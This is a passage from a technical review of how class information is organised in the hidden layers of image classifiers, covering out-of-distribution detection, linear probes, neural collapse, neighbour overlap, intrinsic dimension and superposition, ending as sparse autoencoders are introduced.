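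Most of these units carry class information, because they are silent for some classes and active for others. This was true of 51% to 79% of the layer's units on the three ten-class datasets and of nearly every unit on CIFAR-100. The pattern does not resemble a one-hot code, in which each unit would be silent for all classes except one. On CIFAR-100, the average unit was silent for 56 classes and active for at least some images of the other 44. On MNIST, the average unit was silent for only two or three of the ten digits.

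To correct for silent units, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto kept only units that were silent for fewer than 20% of classes. The within-class graph variability still rose to between 47 and 217 times its initial value on the ten-class datasets. The result for distances between classes is weaker. With the correction, the distance ended at almost six times its initial value on FashionMNIST, but only slightly above it on MNIST and slightly below it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the correction left 161 of the 4,096 units.

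The correction is also incomplete, because with ten classes the rule keeps units that are silent for one class, and these can still affect the distances. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto report that even among the remaining units, the difference in silent units and the graph distance have correlations of 0.57 to 0.98. They recommend repeating the experiment with an activation function that rarely produces exact zeros, which would be a better test. They used only one random split for each training run, tested no convolutional networks and did not vary weight decay or the number of images. The silent units are easier to interpret than the graph distances, because one can count them without choosing how to handle an undefined correlation.

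### Unfamiliar images

A classifier gives every picture one of its training classes, even if the picture shows something else. Class statistics can help to detect such cases, because an unfamiliar image may lie far from all class means. Ponde and colleagues tested this with a profile for each class. They divide the class mean by the sum of its entries, which gives the share $Q_c(k)$ of total activation in each unit $k$. They turn a new image into shares $P(k)$ in the same way and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

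$$\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q_c(k)}$$

The measure is zero if the image has the same shares as the class and grows as the shares differ more. Like cosine similarity, it ignores the overall strength of the activations. It works only if the activations are never negative.

Pictures of cats, dogs and cars had low divergences from the profiles of their own groups. Microscope images and rangoli, decorative floor patterns from South Asia, had much higher ones, even though Ponde and colleagues compared them with profiles made from images of the same kind. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the networks' most common prediction covered only 12% to 15% of microscope images and 14% to 22% of rangoli. A group of pictures that looks coherent to people therefore need not form a compact group in the penultimate layer if the network was never trained to recognise it.

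The same measure gave mixed results for changes within a familiar category. Street scenes from Turkey differed clearly from a profile of Indian streets, but standing cats matched a profile of sleeping cats as well as other sleeping cats did. Ponde and colleagues suggest that the networks respond to differences in traffic, vegetation and road markings but respond little to a cat's pose. The comparison is not quite fair because the street scenes came from two datasets, which may also differ in cameras and image quality, while all the cats came from one.

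For single images, a common method uses the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and others proposed calculating the mean of each class and one shared covariance matrix, $\hat\Sigma$, from the training images. The squared distance of a new activation vector $h$ from class $c$ is then

$$d_c(h)=(h-m_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-m_c)$$

If the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold, the method flags the image as unfamiliar. Users typically set the threshold so that the method accepts 95% of held-out images from the training classes. A later version by Müller and Hein, Mahalanobis++, first scales every activation vector to length 1.

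*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) combines the distance from an image to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means, and treats a high variance as a sign that the image is familiar. An image from a training class tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar image is often at a similar distance from many.

Neural collapse explains why the variance can help. If all class means are a distance $K$ apart and an image lies exactly on one of them, its squared distances are 0 for that class and $K^2$ for the others, with a variance of $K^4(C-1)/C^2$. An image at the overall mean is equally far from every class, so its variance is zero. But the variance alone would miss some unfamiliar images. If an image differs from a class mean only in a direction in which the classes do not differ, its squared distance to every class is larger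 by the same amount. This leaves the variance as high as that of a familiar image but increases the smallest distance, so each part of the score can detect images that the other misses.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, the average variance for familiar images was higher than the median variance for each of six unfamiliar datasets. This comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, because a few very high values can raise an average without affecting a median. The benchmark results are stronger evidence. Kim and Yoon report that their method beat all the others they tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that it beat the other Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is an average over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

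The variance separates familiar from unfamiliar images less well in ViT-B. The model's penultimate layer has 768 units, but 1,000 class means can be equally far apart only in at least 999 dimensions. Kim and Yoon attribute the weaker separation to this shortage, because unequal spacing between the class means makes even a familiar image's distances to the other classes less uniform.

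## How class structure changes from layer to layer

Measuring the same quantity at every layer can show where in a network the classes appear. Researchers have mainly done this in four ways. Each method responds to a different property of the activations, so the answers can differ:

| Method | What it measures at each layer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How accurately a linear readout recovers the class | Whether the classes are compact |
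| Spread ratio | How widely images scatter around their class mean, relative to the differences between class means | A class made of several tight groups |
| Neighbours | Whether the images closest to a given image share its class | Class differences that contribute little to the distances |
| Dimension | Along how many directions the images vary | Which images belong to which class |

### Linear probes

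In 2016, Alain and Bengio placed probes in a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. After each of the network's 16 blocks, they averaged every channel over its positions, trained a probe on the averages and measured its error on validation images:

| Part of the network | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Stage 2 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Stage 3 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
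| Stage 4 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Stage 5 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error rises only once, from 76% to 77% between stages 3 and 4. Probes in later stages receive more numbers per image, which could explain part of the improvement. But all six probes in stage 4 receive 1,024 numbers, and the error still falls by 26 percentage points within that stage. Averaging may also put the early layers at a disadvantage, because it discards where in the picture an edge or colour occurs.

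It may seem odd that later layers do better, because no layer can add information about the class. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(y;h_{k+1})\le I(y;h_k)$$

Here $I(y;h_k)$ is the mutual information between the label $y$ and the activation vector $h_k$ of layer $k$. Alain and Bengio give the example of a network that decides whether a picture contains a lion. The answer is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain. Later layers can only put that information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

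Suppose a layer has two units, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that take the values −1 and 1 in all four combinations equally often. An image belongs to class A if the two values are equal and to class B if they differ. No flat boundary classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. The next layer computes $\max(x_1+x_2,0)$ and $\max(-x_1-x_2,0)$. Images of class A become (2,0) or (0,2), and every image of class B becomes (0,0), so the sum of the two new units identifies the class. This layer loses information, because the two kinds of class B image now look the same, but the best possible accuracy of a linear probe rises from 75% to 100%.

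A probe can also do well in an untrained layer. Alain and Bengio put probes in a small convolutional network for MNIST before training it. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the randomly initialized layers, with the largest improvement at the first step that sets negative values to zero.

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) compared a trained VGG-16 with one that had random weights. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of 100 units per layer to distinguish ten ImageNet classes. For about the first half of the network's depth, the classifiers did about as well on the random network as on the trained one. They did better on the trained network only in later layers. Without a random network as a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a classifier's accuracy in early layers results from training the network.

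Muratore and colleagues also measured how much information single units carry about the class. In the trained network, the average per unit stayed low for the first half of the layers, rose in the last convolutional layers and increased abruptly in the fully connected ones. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in the whole activation vector, not in each unit. A layer can lose information overall while its individual units carry more of what remains.

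### Spread within and between classes

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, calculated the neural collapse measures layer by layer. They trained a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used squared error without data augmentation, and measured activations on training images. Unlike Alain and Bengio, they kept the activations at every position instead of averaging each channel.

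The variability measure $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})/C$ fell steadily in the shallower layers and levelled off well before the end of the network, but the angles between class means continued to approach those of a simplex ETF through the deeper layers. Networks with two other activation functions behaved similarly.

Parker and colleagues also counted how often the nearest-class-mean rule at each layer disagreed with the network's final answer. The disagreement reached zero in fairly shallow layers on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. Easy datasets therefore seem to need only part of the network, although this may not hold for new images.

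CIFAR-100 was also the exception for the variability measure, which was noisy on that dataset and did not fall significantly during training. The finding that classes shrink mainly in shallow layers therefore comes from datasets with ten classes.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, used a simpler measure, the share of the total variance that lies within classes:

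$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

They counted a layer as collapsed if this share was below about 0.2. In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on four ten-class datasets, they found a layer after which the share stayed below the threshold. The nearest-class-mean rule agreed with the network in the collapsed layers, but the class means came close to a simplex ETF only in the deepest of them.

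This threshold is much looser than neural collapse in the original sense, because at a share of 0.2 the within-class variance is still a quarter of the between-class variance. However, the share includes spread in every direction and Parker and colleagues' measure does not, so the classes in shallow layers may not be compact even where their measure is low.

Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to learn the weights of its collapsed layers. They built ten-layer fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, fixed the weights of the later layers as simplex ETFs and trained only the earlier ones. Fixing layers 7 to 10, which normally collapse, did not reduce accuracy, but fixing earlier layers as well did. This is stronger evidence than the spread measurements alone that most of what these networks need to learn from the images is learned in their earlier layers.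 Both datasets are easy, though, and harder tasks may require training more of the layers.

### A constant factor per layer

In *A law of data separation in deep learning* (2023), Hangfeng He and Weijie Su proposed that each layer improves the separation of the classes by roughly the same factor. If $D_l$ is the within-class spread relative to the between-class spread after layer $l$, such a law has the form

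$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

Suppose $D_0$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.5. The ratio falls to 1.25 after three layers and to about 0.01 after ten, so the first three layers account for almost 88% of the total reduction. On a linear scale, this looks like an early fall followed by a plateau, much like the pattern Parker and colleagues describe. A plot of $\log D_l$ distinguishes the law from a real plateau, because it is a straight line under the law and flattens if the improvement stops. The CIFAR-100 networks probably fit neither pattern, because they did not show the usual decline with depth.

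Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived a law of this form mathematically. A deep linear network multiplies its activations by weights at each layer but applies no nonlinear function. With $C$ classes and $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units each, the ratio $R_l=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ follows

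$$R_l=R_0\left(\frac{t_W}{t_B}\right)^l, \qquad t_W=1-\frac{C}{N}, \qquad t_B=1+\frac{r-C}{N}$$

Each layer multiplies the within-class variance by $t_W$ and the between-class variance by $t_B$, apart from a factor common to both. The number $r$, which depends on the data and the network, is positive, so $t_B$ is always larger than $t_W$ and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance falls at every layer.

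In wide networks, $r$ depends on depth and width only through $L/N$, and the total reduction is approximately

$$\frac{R_L}{R_0}\approx e^{-rL/N}$$

For example, with ten classes and $r=100$, a network with ten layers of 1,000 units reduces the ratio to 0.382 of its initial value, and one with twenty layers of 2,000 units reduces it to 0.375. The results are similar because the second network has twice as many layers, but each has about half the effect.

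The law assumes that swapping two images of a class, or two whole classes, leaves the pattern of similarities among the inputs unchanged. This means that cats, for example, could not look more like dogs than like trucks. The class means would then already form a simplex ETF at the input, so the law cannot explain how equal angles arise. The law also describes the most probable trained network in a statistical theory, and individual training runs can differ from that network.

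Gawade and colleagues tested the law by training linear networks with 16 hidden layers on artificial data with four classes. The ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers and then fell by the predicted factor. They also applied the underlying theory to a small nonlinear network. The theory correctly predicted a decrease with depth but underestimated the collapse in the deeper layers.

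In linear networks, the best possible linear classifier of a layer's activations cannot improve with depth, even though the spread ratio falls at every layer. The layers up to any point combine into a single linear step, so every linear readout of a hidden layer is also a linear readout of the input.

### Neighbours and density peaks

ImageNet has far more classes than the datasets in most of these experiments, and its classes form a hierarchy. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied 300 images from each of 300 ImageNet classes in several ResNet and VGG networks. At each layer, they found the $k=30$ nearest neighbours of every image by Euclidean distance and calculated the share with the same label. The average over all $n=90{,}000$ images is the neighbour overlap:

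$$\chi_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{\text{neighbours of image } i \text{ in its own class}}{k}$$

Random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.003, because only 299 of the other 89,999 images share a given image's class.

To find larger groups, Doimo and colleagues estimated how densely the images lie around each point:

$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{n\,\omega_d\,r_i^{\,d}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from image $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d$ is the dimension of the data, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. An image is the centre of a density peak if it has a higher density than all its neighbours and is not a neighbour of any denser image. Every other image joins the group of its nearest denser neighbour. The method then merges two peaks if the dip in density between them is too small to be statistically reliable. It does not use the labels. Unlike k-means,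 it does not require the number of groups in advance or favour round groups.

A ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, developed the following structure. Some of the overlap values come from Diego Doimo's 2022 doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, which extends the earlier work.

| Layer | Neighbour overlap | Density peaks |
|---|---|---|
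| Input | Near 0 | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 (end of stage 3) | Near 0 | One |
| 97 | Near 0 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts |
| 142 (end of stage 4) | 0.10 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | 0.2 | Groups such as spiders, insects, dogs and cars |
| 148 | 0.5 | Some single classes, such as "iPod" and "piggy bank", and groups of similar ones |
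| 151 (end of stage 5) | 0.7 | Many single classes |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | About one per class |

The network separates broad groups in much earlier layers than single classes, although its labels name only the classes. The groups split into kinds of animal or vehicle before they split into individual classes. Some of this hierarchy remains in the output layer, where the density between peaks is higher for similar dog breeds, and mammals lie apart from other animals.

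The early division is rough, however. Doimo and colleagues compared the peaks with the labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how many pairs of images are together in both groupings or apart in both. It averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for a perfect match. For animals and artefacts, it reached only 0.22 at layer 142. If the two peaks were equally large and equally pure, about 73% of the images would be in the right peak.

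Doimo and colleagues describe the late change as abrupt. Up to layer 142, about 95% of an image's neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next, and replacing half of them took 20 to 30 layers. The share of neighbours that stayed the same then dropped to 55% in a single layer. The images did not all change together. At layer 151, some were surrounded almost entirely by images of their own class, while others still had neighbours from a mix of classes.

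How abrupt the change looks depends on the data and the measure. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture showed a smoother increase in overlap, and on MNIST the overlap was already 0.78 at the input. Doimo and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment, a general measure of how similar two layers are. It rose steadily towards the output when based on the overall arrangement of images, but sharply when it counted only very close pairs. Narrowing the range that counted as close made the rise sharper.

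All the ImageNet images in these measurements came from the training set, so the overlap in the last layers would probably be lower for new images. This matters less for the early division into animals and artefacts, because the network could not have learned those groups directly from its labels.

### A Vision Transformer and a model without labels

The thesis applied the same methods to a Vision Transformer with 24 blocks that classifies 85% of ImageNet test images correctly, using the class token at the start of each block. The neighbour overlap rose more gradually in this model. It was about 0.4 by block 12, stayed near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and reached 0.75 at the output.

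Broad groups again came first, but much earlier in the network than in the ResNet-152. After block 7, two groups had separated from the rest, one of about 7,000 images (80% animals) and one of about 11,000 (90% animals). Another 40,000 images remained in one mixed peak. Between blocks 13 and 18, about 16% of the images lay in more than 150 smaller groups, each made up almost entirely of either animals or objects. Many of these groups matched a single class.

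At the output, the transformer had about 605 density peaks for 300 classes, and the ResNet-152 had 354. The transformer split some classes into several groups, but its groups were less mixed than the ResNet's. The thesis attributes the fact that peaks appear early partly to the many nonlinear steps within each block. The thesis examined only one Vision Transformer, so the difference may not hold for newer ones with other designs or training methods.

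The thesis also examined Image GPT, a transformer trained without labels to predict the next pixel. Its neighbour overlap reached 0.35 around layer 20, almost as high as the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, which was trained with labels. It then fell to zero by the end of the network. Since the output of Image GPT has to describe pixels, grouping images by class would not be useful there.

### The number of directions the images occupy

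A layer with 2,048 units has 2,048 axes, but the images may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along this surface. A common way to estimate it, which Facco and others introduced, needs only two distances per image. Let $\mu_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest one. If the density is nearly constant around each image, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

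$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_i\log\mu_i}$$

The average of $\log\mu_i$ is $1/d$. In 20 dimensions this average is 0.05, so the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first. In two dimensions it is 0.5, so the second neighbour is typically about 65% further away. The thesis uses an extension called Gride, which also includes more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of noise.

Ansuini and others reported in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension first rises and then falls across the layers of many convolutional networks. In the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, it peaks around layer 34, where the images form a single density peak, and falls to about 20 at the output. This pattern comes from training. In the untrained network, the dimension falls from 45 after the first convolution to 18. During training, the rise appears within the first 8 to 13 of 90 epochs. The Vision Transformer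 also has its main peak in the first third of the network, but its dimension rises slightly again, from 21 to 23, between blocks 15 and 19.

Rangamani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in another measure, the stable rank of images' deviations from their class mean. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the most variable direction, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three axes give a stable rank of 1.5. They suggest that the network first spreads the images over many directions, where class boundaries are easier to find, and later keeps only the most useful directions.

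The rise may also occur because early layers remove differences that dominate the pixels, such as brightness, so that many smaller differences become more important. Muratore and colleagues measured how much information single units in VGG-16 contain about such properties. Information about brightness dropped sharply in the first layers. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edges and corners peaked in the fifth, before declining in later layers. When they kept the trained early layers and gave the later ones random weights, the network retained more information about brightness and contrast, so training contributes to the loss.

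They also found that dimension rises and then falls across four areas of the rat visual cortex, where an earlier study had found a similar loss of brightness and contrast information. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is only correlational because neither experiment changed the dimension while keeping everything else constant.

The dimension is a poor guide to the classes. Doimo and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on MNIST digits they had shrunk and moved to random positions. The neighbour overlap rose with depth, but the dimension stayed almost constant. The dimension also cannot show whether a class has become compact, because shrinking a class to a thousandth of its width leaves all the ratios $\mu_i$ unchanged. In the output layer of a ResNet-152, images of a single ImageNet class still varied along 19 directions on average, ranging from 13 to 29 across the classes examined.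 The network was hardly more accurate on classes with a lower dimension.

### When the methods disagree about a layer

The clearest disagreement concerns the end of stage 4 in residual networks trained on ImageNet. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, a linear probe at this point correctly classifies 49% of validation images into 1,000 classes. At the same point in the ResNet-152, only 10% of an image's neighbours share its class, and the density peaks do not match the classes at all. The networks differ, but the neighbour test was easier because it used only 300 classes and drew its images from the training set.

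Part of the explanation is that an overlap of 0.10 is roughly 30 times the level expected by chance. It means that about three of an image's 30 neighbours share its class. If the other 27 belong to many different classes, the correct class can still be the most common one. Every neighbour from another class lowers the overlap, whereas a probe only has to give the correct class the highest score. A probe can also ignore directions that dominate the distances but carry no class information.

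A few unusual images can also lower the overlap. At layer 34 of the ResNet-152, simple pictures such as dots or blobs on a plain background were neighbours of many other images, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Such a picture shares its class with at most 299 other images, so it lowers the overlap of almost every image that has it as a neighbour.

Neighbours and density peaks can also give different results, although both depend on distances. At layer 20 of Image GPT, about a third of an image's neighbours share its class, but the density peaks match the 300 classes no better than random groups would. Images of the same class can lie close together without a low-density region around them, in which case the method finds no separate peak for that class.

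The ARI can also fall when class structure becomes finer. After layer 142 of the ResNet-152, the ARI for animals and artefacts drops from 0.22 to 0 because the two large peaks break up into many small ones. The index counts two animals in different peaks as a disagreement, even if both peaks contain only animals. In VGG19, the ARI fell after a pooling step because the step moved two large peaks closer together and the algorithm merged them, although their images had not mixed.

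Probes have the opposite weakness. In the ResNet-152, the accuracy of a probe for animals versus objects levels off near its maximum around layer 124 and stays there until the output. Its accuracy therefore does not distinguish layers with two broad groups from later layers with hundreds of small ones, whereas the density peaks clearly do.

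## Why intermediate layers look unstructured to the eye

Plots of an intermediate layer's activations often show no separate classes, even when a linear probe can recover many of them. The images that most activate a single unit may also have nothing obvious in common. Several properties of activations can cause this. A layer may have more than one of them, and each requires a different test.

### Weak signals in many units

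Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and the images belong equally often to class A or class B. Within each class, the units' activations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit's mean activation is 0.2 higher for A than for B. The two distributions overlap almost completely, so a histogram of any single unit's activations shows one hump.

Adding up $k$ of these units makes the classes easier to tell apart. The difference between the class totals grows in proportion to $k$, while the standard deviation of the totals grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. A threshold halfway between the two average totals classifies a share $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$ of images correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

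| Units added up | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

No linear readout of the 1,000 units can do better than this sum.

Distances between images barely reflect the difference between the classes. On average, each unit adds 2 to the squared distance between two images of the same class and 2.04 to the squared distance between images of different classes. The totals are 2,000 and 2,040, or distances of 44.7 and 45.2, so pairs from different classes are only about 1% farther apart. This gap is smaller than the chance variation in distances between pairs of the same class, which have a standard deviation of about 1. For any given image, a random image of its own class is closer than a random image of the other class only about 64% of the time.

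The contrast is even greater with more classes. Suppose there are 300 classes with 300 images each, and every pair of class means is as far apart as those of A and B. By a rough calculation, the best linear readout would classify about 93% of images correctly, but only about 2% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours would share its class. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP start from these neighbours, so their plots would show little class structure. The same geometry could explain much of the difference between probe and nearest-neighbour results at the end of stage 4 in residual networks.

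The calculation depends on the units being independent. If every pair of units had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, the sum of all 1,000 would classify only 83% of images correctly. Adding more units of this kind could not raise that above 84%, because the units would share some random variation that summing does not average out. But if half the units had a higher mean for A and half for B, subtracting one half from the other would cancel the shared variation and restore accuracy to 99.9%.

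One can test for weak signals by fitting probes to increasingly large random sets of units and measuring their accuracy on held-out images. A gradual rise in accuracy, like the one in the table, suggests that many units contribute a little. If a few strong units carry most of the information about a class, a probe on the best of them will do almost as well as a probe on the whole layer. Agrawal and colleagues tested an AlexNet-type network and found that most classes fell between these extremes. To see how much correlations between units matter, one can shuffle each unit's values among images of the same class and fit the probe again. The shuffle keeps the class means but removes the correlations within each class.

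### Larger variation unrelated to the class

A PCA plot would still show the classes if weak signals were the only obstacle. In the example, the class direction gives equal weight to every unit. The class means lie $0.2\sqrt{1000}\approx 6.3$ apart along it, which contributes a variance of 10. Variation within each class adds 1, for a total of 11, while every direction perpendicular to it has a variance of 1. With enough images, the first PCA axis would therefore be the class direction, and the plot would show two separate groups.

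Now suppose that the images also vary along two directions at right angles to the class direction, perhaps the brightness of the picture and the size of the object, each with a variance of 25. These nuisance directions would become the two axes of the PCA plot, and the class direction would be the third component. As with the two parallel lines earlier, the classes would not be visible in the plot, though the linear readout would still be 99.9% accurate. The nuisance directions would also increase the chance differences between distances by about half, so neighbours would be even less informative.

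Real images do vary in such ways. Brightness, for instance, roughly separated the two density peaks at the input of the ResNet-152. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, made a t-SNE map of CIFAR-10 images in which average colour determined the layout more than class did. They based the map on a separate network's general measure of how similar two pictures look, so it does not show how much of the variance in a particular intermediate layer comes from colour.

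A direct test would measure brightness, colour and object size for each image and calculate how much of each principal component they explain, compared with the class labels. Plotting later components may be enough to reveal the classes. Another option is linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction $\theta$ with the largest ratio

$$\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma_B\,\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma_W\,\theta}$$

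In the example, this ratio is 10 for the class direction and zero for both nuisance directions. Like a linear probe, the method uses the labels, so the plot should show held-out images.

### One image as many vectors

A convolutional layer gives each image a grid of activation vectors. Stage 3 of ResNet-50, for example, has 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid. One can join all the numbers into a single vector of 401,408 entries, average each channel over the grid to get 512 numbers, or treat the 784 positions as separate vectors of 512 numbers. The choice affects whether classes are visible, because a position may cover only an ear or a patch of grass.

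Suppose each picture has 16 positions, each showing either fur or grass. Pictures of class A have 10 positions with grass and 6 with fur, and pictures of class B have the reverse. Clustering the positions gives a grass cluster and a fur cluster, each with 62.5% of its members from one class and 37.5% from the other, so neither cluster corresponds to a class. But the average over positions differs between the classes by the same amount in every picture, so the pooled vectors separate the classes perfectly.

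In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) trained a plain six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and sorted each layer's activation vectors into 40 clusters. They labelled each cluster with its most common class and measured the distances between cluster centres. In layers 3 to 5, clusters with the same label lay increasingly close together.

Konforti and colleagues clustered the vectors at single positions in a ResNet20 trained on the same images. These clusters did not group by class, even in the uppermost layers, where each position depends on the whole picture. The most common class in a cluster also accounted for a relatively low share of its members. They concluded that the network recognises a class from several dissimilar patterns that appear together in different parts of the image.

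Their next experiment supports this. They treated the clusters as "visual words", counted how often each word occurred in an image, and trained a linear classifier on the counts. In the last layer they modelled, 50 words were enough for the error to approach the network's own 8.8%. Counts of local patterns can therefore identify a class even though they omit the patterns' positions in the image. The best results came from using the class labels to adjust the clusters, so the experiment does not show that clusters found without labels would do as well.

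The comparison between the two networks is less conclusive because the networks differ in architecture as well as in what Konforti and colleagues clustered. A cleaner test would use one convolutional layer, cluster its position vectors and its pooled vectors separately, and compare both sets of clusters with the class labels. If only the pooled vectors group by class, the difference comes from how the vectors are formed.

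### Parts, textures and colours that classes share

Even a layer with clear clusters can look unstructured to someone who colours the images by class, because the clusters may represent something else. To see what intermediate patterns contribute, Konforti and colleagues traced a class backwards through a network. For a word $s$ in one layer, they scored each word $t$ in the modelled layer below by

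$$Q_t\log\frac{P(t\mid s)}{P(t)}$$

where $Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the part of the picture that $s$ depends on. The fraction compares how common $t$ is there with how common it is in general. A word that occurs six times and is four times as common as usual scores $6\log 4$, or about 8.3.

For "pineapple" in VGG-16, the most influential words in the top modelled layer showed grassy heads, pineapple bodies and rough textures with a round lower edge. The grassy heads depended mainly on words for vegetation one modelled layer below, and these in turn on green textures and diagonal lines. The pineapple bodies could be traced to yellow and brown textures. Green textures and diagonal lines also appear in images of many other classes, so a cluster built around them would mix those classes.

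The same shared patterns can lead to errors. VGG-16 misclassified one picture of a pineapple as a swing, and the words behind this classification showed vertical rope-like shapes, sand and foliage. The rope-like shapes came from words for vertical stripes and lines in lower layers. Konforti and colleagues chose the words' names by looking at examples, so the names are only approximate. To save memory, they modelled just one class and the classes that the network confuses with it in each graph, so the graphs cannot show how widely a pattern is shared across all 1,000 classes.

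Position vectors can still form meaningful groups. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) took the vector at one fixed position for each image from a middle layer of InceptionV1 and clustered these vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. By inspection, most clusters had a single theme, and some matched particular kinds of animal. This is consistent with the ResNet20 result, since a cluster can have a coherent theme without matching a class.

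Testing this explanation requires images labelled by part, material and colour as well as by class. If the layer's clusters match the part, material or colour labels better than they match the class labels, the layer has structure other than class structure. The comparison should include an untrained network as a baseline.

### Units that respond to unrelated features

Looking at single units can also hide a layer's structure, because some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly boats. A gallery of its top images looks like a random mixture, even if the layer as a whole records each of these features clearly.

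Superposition is one explanation. In this account, the layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space. If $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength in a given image, the activation vector is

$$h=\sum_j a_j f_j$$

where most $a_j$ are zero for any one image. There are more directions than units, so they cannot all be at right angles. Each unit therefore contributes to several features.

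A layer with two units can represent three features in this way, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the next layer reads each feature by computing $\max(f_j^\top h,0)$. When only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1 for feature 1 and $-0.5$ for the others, and the max removes this interference by setting the negative values to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both present, their readouts fall to 0.5 each, while the readout for feature 3 is still zero. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and every readout is zero, so the scheme works only if few features occur together.

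Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer of 512 units, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. As a result, many more than 512 features can have nearly perpendicular directions. If 20 other features of strength 1 are present, they typically change a feature's readout by about 0.2, which is small enough to tell present features from absent ones for most purposes.

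Superposition matters more when inspecting individual units than when plotting a whole layer, because a rotation that mixes features across the axes doesn't change the distances between images. Explaining a plot without clusters still requires weak signals, nuisance variation or shared features.

### Evidence for superposition in vision models

A polysemantic unit alone is weak evidence for superposition. Units can respond to several classes even when there are as many units as classes, as in the rotated one-hot codes.

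Klindt and colleagues looked for directions that are easier to interpret than the units. They took the output of stage 2 in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged its 256 channels over positions and used k-means to find directions. For each unit and each k-means direction, they took the five images with the highest activation and measured how similar they looked, using an automatic measure instead of human judges. This measure agreed moderately well with people's choices in an earlier experiment on early layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.71.

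The top images for the k-means directions were more alike than those for single units. Adding the activations of two units usually made the top images less alike, but it made them more alike for a good fraction of pairs. Some recognisable features therefore seem to involve several units.

The result does not establish that the features outnumber the units. K-means had the same advantage with 128 directions as with 256 or 512, and 128 directions would fit into 256 units without superposition. K-means also groups images with similar activations by design, which favours it in a test of whether the top images look similar. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and k-means directions in an untrained network too. In that network, colour was a better guide than the class label to which images activate a unit or direction, but the class label became more informative after training.

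### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model to find directions that may represent single features. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from $z$:

$$z=\max(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc},0),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

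Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is that feature's strength. The method does not use class labels.

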